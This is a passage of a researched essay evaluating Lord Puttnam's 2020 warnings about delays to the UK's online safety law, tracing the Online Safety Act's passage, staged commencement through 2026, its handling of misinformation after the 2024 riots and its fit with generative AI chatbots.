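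Others were harsher. Lord Harris of Haringey called the response complacent, and Lord Mitchell suspected that a junior official had written it under the instruction "Write 25 pages and say nothing". Both had served on the committee, so they could hardly be neutral about the reply to it. Lord Clement-Jones, who had not been on the committee, also thought the response negative, but he spoke for the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party.

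Parkinson began by apologising for how long the debate had taken to arrange. His reply was most substantial on fines and on Ofcom's access to information. But Lord Bassam, speaking for Labour, had asked how many of the 45 recommendations the government supported and how many it had decided to act on, and Parkinson did not give a number for either.

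## Did events bear out the forecast, and did his pressure change anything?

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, the year the NSPCC had warned of. Platforms did not have to comply with its main duties until 2025, slightly later than Puttnam's committee had forecast. The forecast was this close partly by luck, because ministers produced a draft bill sooner than the committee had feared, but almost everything after that took longer.

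### From the full response to Royal Assent

Ministers published their full response to the white paper consultation on 15 December 2020. Baroness Barran told the Lords the next day that the legislation would be ready in 2021 and that ministers were "now working at pace", according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms Consultation* (2020). Baroness Grender, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the move but called it "achingly slow".

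The draft bill followed in May 2021. The minutes of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill include the Lords motion of 19 July to set up the committee, with members from both Houses. The committee started work three days later under the Conservative MP Damian Collins and published its report on 14 December (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, 2021). Puttnam had promised that such a committee would need eight weeks at most, but this one took nearly five months, including the summer recess. In *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) counted more than 230 pieces of written evidence and over 50 witnesses.

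On 17 March 2022, ministers said in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022) that they had taken up 66 of the committee's recommendations. They formally introduced the bill the same month.

Progress then slowed. MPs were due to finish with the bill in July 2022, but ministers postponed the last Commons stages after Boris Johnson resigned as prime minister. According to PoliticsHome's *Flagship Online Safety Bill Delayed For Second Time In Four Months*, they also dropped the new date of 1 November, days after Rishi Sunak took office. The bill did not reach the Lords until January 2023. It received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, nineteen months after its introduction, according to Woodhouse (2026) in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

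### When the duties began, and what is still missing

The joint committee had urged Ofcom to start writing its codes of practice at once, so that they would be ready when the bill became law. Ofcom published the first on 16 December 2024, nearly fourteen months after Royal Assent. According to Ofcom's *important dates for online safety compliance*, publishers of pornography had to check users' ages from 17 January 2025, all services covered by the Act had to comply with the duties on illegal content from 17 March, and services that children were likely to use had to protect them from other harmful content from 25 July.

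A good deal of the Act is still not in operation in late 2026. Ofcom's implementation plan (2023, last updated in July 2026) describes further duties for a small group of "categorised" services, chiefly the largest platforms, on matters such as fraudulent advertising, identity verification, journalism and content of democratic importance. A court challenge to the thresholds for the group ended only in August 2025, and Ofcom published the register of services on 10 July 2026. It plans to settle its policy on the duties by mid-2027 at the latest, and the services will publish their first transparency reports that year. Since April 2026 other services have had to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but search engines are still exempt. Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully in operation by mid-2027, nearly ten years after the green paper.

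Ofcom has been enforcing the parts that do apply, and by 2026 it had opened investigations into nearly 100 services and has fined some of them. It is less clear whether anybody is safer. UK Parliament's *The Online Safety Act* describes an inquiry into that question this year by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. At a hearing on 3 November, the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began.

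In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, the witnesses disagreed about why. Jeremy Wright, who had published the white paper as culture secretary, thought the harms might be multiplying as fast as platforms dealt with them, but also that Ofcom was doing less than the Act allowed. Collins thought Ofcom was misreading its powers. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law, said it was hard to judge so early how well the law was working, partly because the codes had taken so long.

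### How the claims of 2020 turned out

The NSPCC's date was exactly right. The committee had wanted the formal bill by June 2021. Ministers had produced a draft by then, but the bill itself came more than eight months late, so it is fairer to count this as a missed deadline.

The committee was too pessimistic about the draft, which it had implied might not appear before the end of 2021. DCMS's forecast was also wrong. It had promised to have the legislation ready in the parliamentary session then under way, but that session ended in April 2021, before even the draft was published.

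The forecast that the law might not come into effect until "late 2023 or 2024" is harder to judge, because the Act took effect in stages. Some of it took effect in 2024. The Act created several new criminal offences for individuals, and in March 2024 a court convicted someone of cyberflashing, which means sending a person an unwanted picture of genitals. Companies had to begin assessing the risk of illegal content on their services in December 2024 and had until March 2025 to finish.

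But Puttnam was complaining about platforms, and their main duties began between January and July 2025. The committee's range was a little too early, though only by seventeen days for the pornography duty. The illegal content duties applied almost seven and a half years after the green paper, compared with the seven years he had complained of. These errors are small for a forecast made nearly five years ahead, and they show that he was not exaggerating the delay.

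### Whether he was right about the causes

The draft bill came about seven months earlier than the committee's forecast assumed, but Royal Assent came no earlier than forecast.

Some of the delay came from scrutiny that Puttnam himself had asked for, and that time was not all wasted. On the joint committee's advice, ministers listed the most serious offences in the bill itself, expecting this to bring the illegal content duties into force sooner.

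The postponements of 2022 had causes that nobody could have foreseen in 2020. Collins, by then a minister, suggested that the change of prime minister might have caused the second one. There was also a real dispute about legal content that might harm adults. During that summer's leadership contest, Sunak said he wanted to spend time on "the legal but harmful bit" because of its effect on free speech.

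When peers asked about the delay that autumn, Lord Harris, a member of the Puttnam committee, blamed "an internal row within the Conservative Party", as Parallel Parliament records. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, thought one of the problems was that people kept adding things to the bill. Both explanations have some support. In December 2020 Barran had justified leaving out fraud partly by saying this would help ministers act quickly, but in March 2022 ministers added a duty on fraudulent advertising. In November 2022 they dropped their plans for legal content harmful to adults and decided that the largest platforms should instead give adults tools to avoid it. Four years later, Ofcom has still not settled its final policy on those tools or on fraudulent advertising.

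Puttnam blamed the delay on a lack of commitment and suspected lobbying might play a part. Lack of commitment fits 2020, when ministers would not give a date. It fits 2022 less well, since both Sunak and his rival Liz Truss promised to keep the bill. Technology companies lobbied during the bill's passage, as Collins recalled this November, but there is no good evidence that they delayed it.

The bill stalled in 2022 over how far it should regulate what adults can lawfully read and write. The Puttnam committee had wanted a broader law that included a duty of care towards democracy. If ministers had agreed, the argument would probably have been longer and angrier.

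### How much of this was Puttnam's doing?

Lord Lipsey made the largest claim for Puttnam's influence. He told the Lords in March 2022 that the joint committee "flowed directly from our work" (Parallel Parliament, 2022), and predicted that the debate would end much more satisfactorily than if the Puttnam committee's report had never existed. Lipsey had served on the Puttnam committee and was paying tribute to its chairman, so he was bound to be generous.

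The claim has some merit. The committee had recommended that members of both Houses examine the draft together. Parliament set up a joint committee to do this a year later, and Baroness Kidron served on both committees. But Oliver Dowden had already promised pre-legislative scrutiny in April 2020, two months before the report came out. The choice of committee remained open, and Puttnam was not alone in wanting a joint one. In December 2020 Grender told the Lords that Lord McNally would suggest a joint committee if he were asking a question.

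McNally, a Liberal Democrat who had served with Puttnam on the 2002 committee, had also tried a more direct method. He introduced a private member's bill (one from an individual member instead of the government) to make Ofcom prepare for a new online harms regulator. Kent and colleagues thought this would effectively force the government to act, which was optimistic because such bills seldom pass without government support. The bill was still awaiting its second reading when they wrote, after a campaign event in November 2020, and it never became law.

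McNally had based his bill on the work of Woods and of William Perrin of Carnegie UK, and these two have the best claim to have shaped the Act. Wright told peers this November that they had persuaded him to choose a duty of care over a list of rules. He had made that choice by April 2019, before the Lords appointed Puttnam's committee. Barran also thanked Carnegie UK for its work when she presented the full response.

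When the bill was in trouble in 2022, campaigners for children were more prominent than Puttnam, who had retired from the Lords the year before. After the second postponement that year, the NSPCC said that families "should not have to pay twice" for turmoil in Westminster. Labour's Lucy Powell cited the inquest into Molly Russell's death, and Kidron used the coroner's report to ask ministers an urgent question in the Lords. MPs resumed work on the bill that December. Ministers may have brought it back then anyway, but bereaved families had made it very hard to drop.

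There is no public evidence that Lord Puttnam's criticism brought any date forward. Before his committee reported, Caroline Dinenage had told MPs when to expect the full response and the draft bill, and both came a little later than that. His criticism may have prevented further delay, but confirming this would require ministers' private papers or a minister who publicly credited him, as Wright credited Woods and Perrin.

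### Misinformation and the riots of 2024

Puttnam had also argued that technology would overtake slow legislation. Misinformation is a poor example of this, because the problem was already well known in 2020 and ministers chose to leave most of it out of the law.

The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm, so damage to public trust does not count. Platforms have to deal with false content if it is illegal or falls within the categories of content harmful to children. Individuals commit an offence if they send a message they know to be false, intending to cause more than trivial harm. Somebody who passes on a false story in good faith does not commit this offence.

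On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport. Within hours people were claiming online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and some gave him a false name. Rioters in several parts of the country then attacked mosques and migrants. Puttnam had warned that delay would cause harm, and much of the Act was not yet in force. But MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee looked at the missing parts and found "little evidence that they would have made a difference" (*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, 2025).

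If the MPs were right, passing the same law sooner would not have helped, and Puttnam's complaint about the law's content mattered more than his complaint about its timing. The MPs recommended that platforms stop promoting claims that fact-checkers had found false, much as Puttnam's committee had five years earlier. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) records their chair, Chi Onwurah, telling the Commons that people had still not recognised misinformation as a harm.

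The government rejected several of the committee's recommendations. It agreed that advertising gave platforms a reason to spread false content but would only keep the matter "under review", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). In June 2026 Ofcom decided that some platforms should have a plan for crises, when illegal content and content harmful to children can spread fast. Such a plan should help with calls to violence but would probably not cover a false rumour about a suspect's religion.

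### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text, images and other content, fits Puttnam's argument better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still in the Commons. By 2026, eight in ten UK children and about two-thirds of adults used AI chatbots, some in both groups for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

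Legislating faster would probably not have prepared the law better for chatbots. If Parliament had passed it in 2021, as the NSPCC wanted, members would have known even less about them. ChatGPT had been in public use for eleven months when the Act became law, yet the Act was still designed mainly around search engines and material that people share with one another.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the Act "already out of date" on generative AI and wanted new legislation. In a reply the committee published in October 2025, the government refused, saying that the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services, although Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was "not entirely clear".

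Ministers were right that the Act treats an AI-generated fake posted on a social network like any other post. The same rules are harder to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot that no other user will see. Ofcom has been testing its powers in this area, and in October it issued an update on an investigation involving Grok, the chatbot on X (Ofcom, 2026).

The science committee repeated its call for legislation in May 2026. On 15 June the government announced age-based restrictions on social media. In *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the restrictions to extend to chatbots. Ofcom's July plan did not yet cover the restrictions or the new duties in this year's Crime and Policing Act.

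Wright still thinks a duty of care copes with change better than a list of rules, which would be "out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it". Some evidence supports this. In December 2025 ministers added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm to the offences that platforms must treat as a priority, and Ofcom settled the changes to its codes and guidance by June 2026. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out stronger measures against such material. Ofcom sent ministers draft changes to its codes the same day, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

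Changes like these take months, whereas the Act took six years from green paper to Royal Assent. That supports the case for passing a flexible law early and filling in the details later. Woods cautioned, though, that Ofcom had concentrated on what the Act specifically mentioned, so a general duty may not cover new technology unless Parliament says so.

On 8 September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, promised another law to make major technology companies build protections for children into devices, as part of a plan to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records her telling MPs that the bill would come "as soon as we can", while ministers worked with colleagues "to get it right". Dinenage gave Puttnam's committee much the same answer in May 2020.
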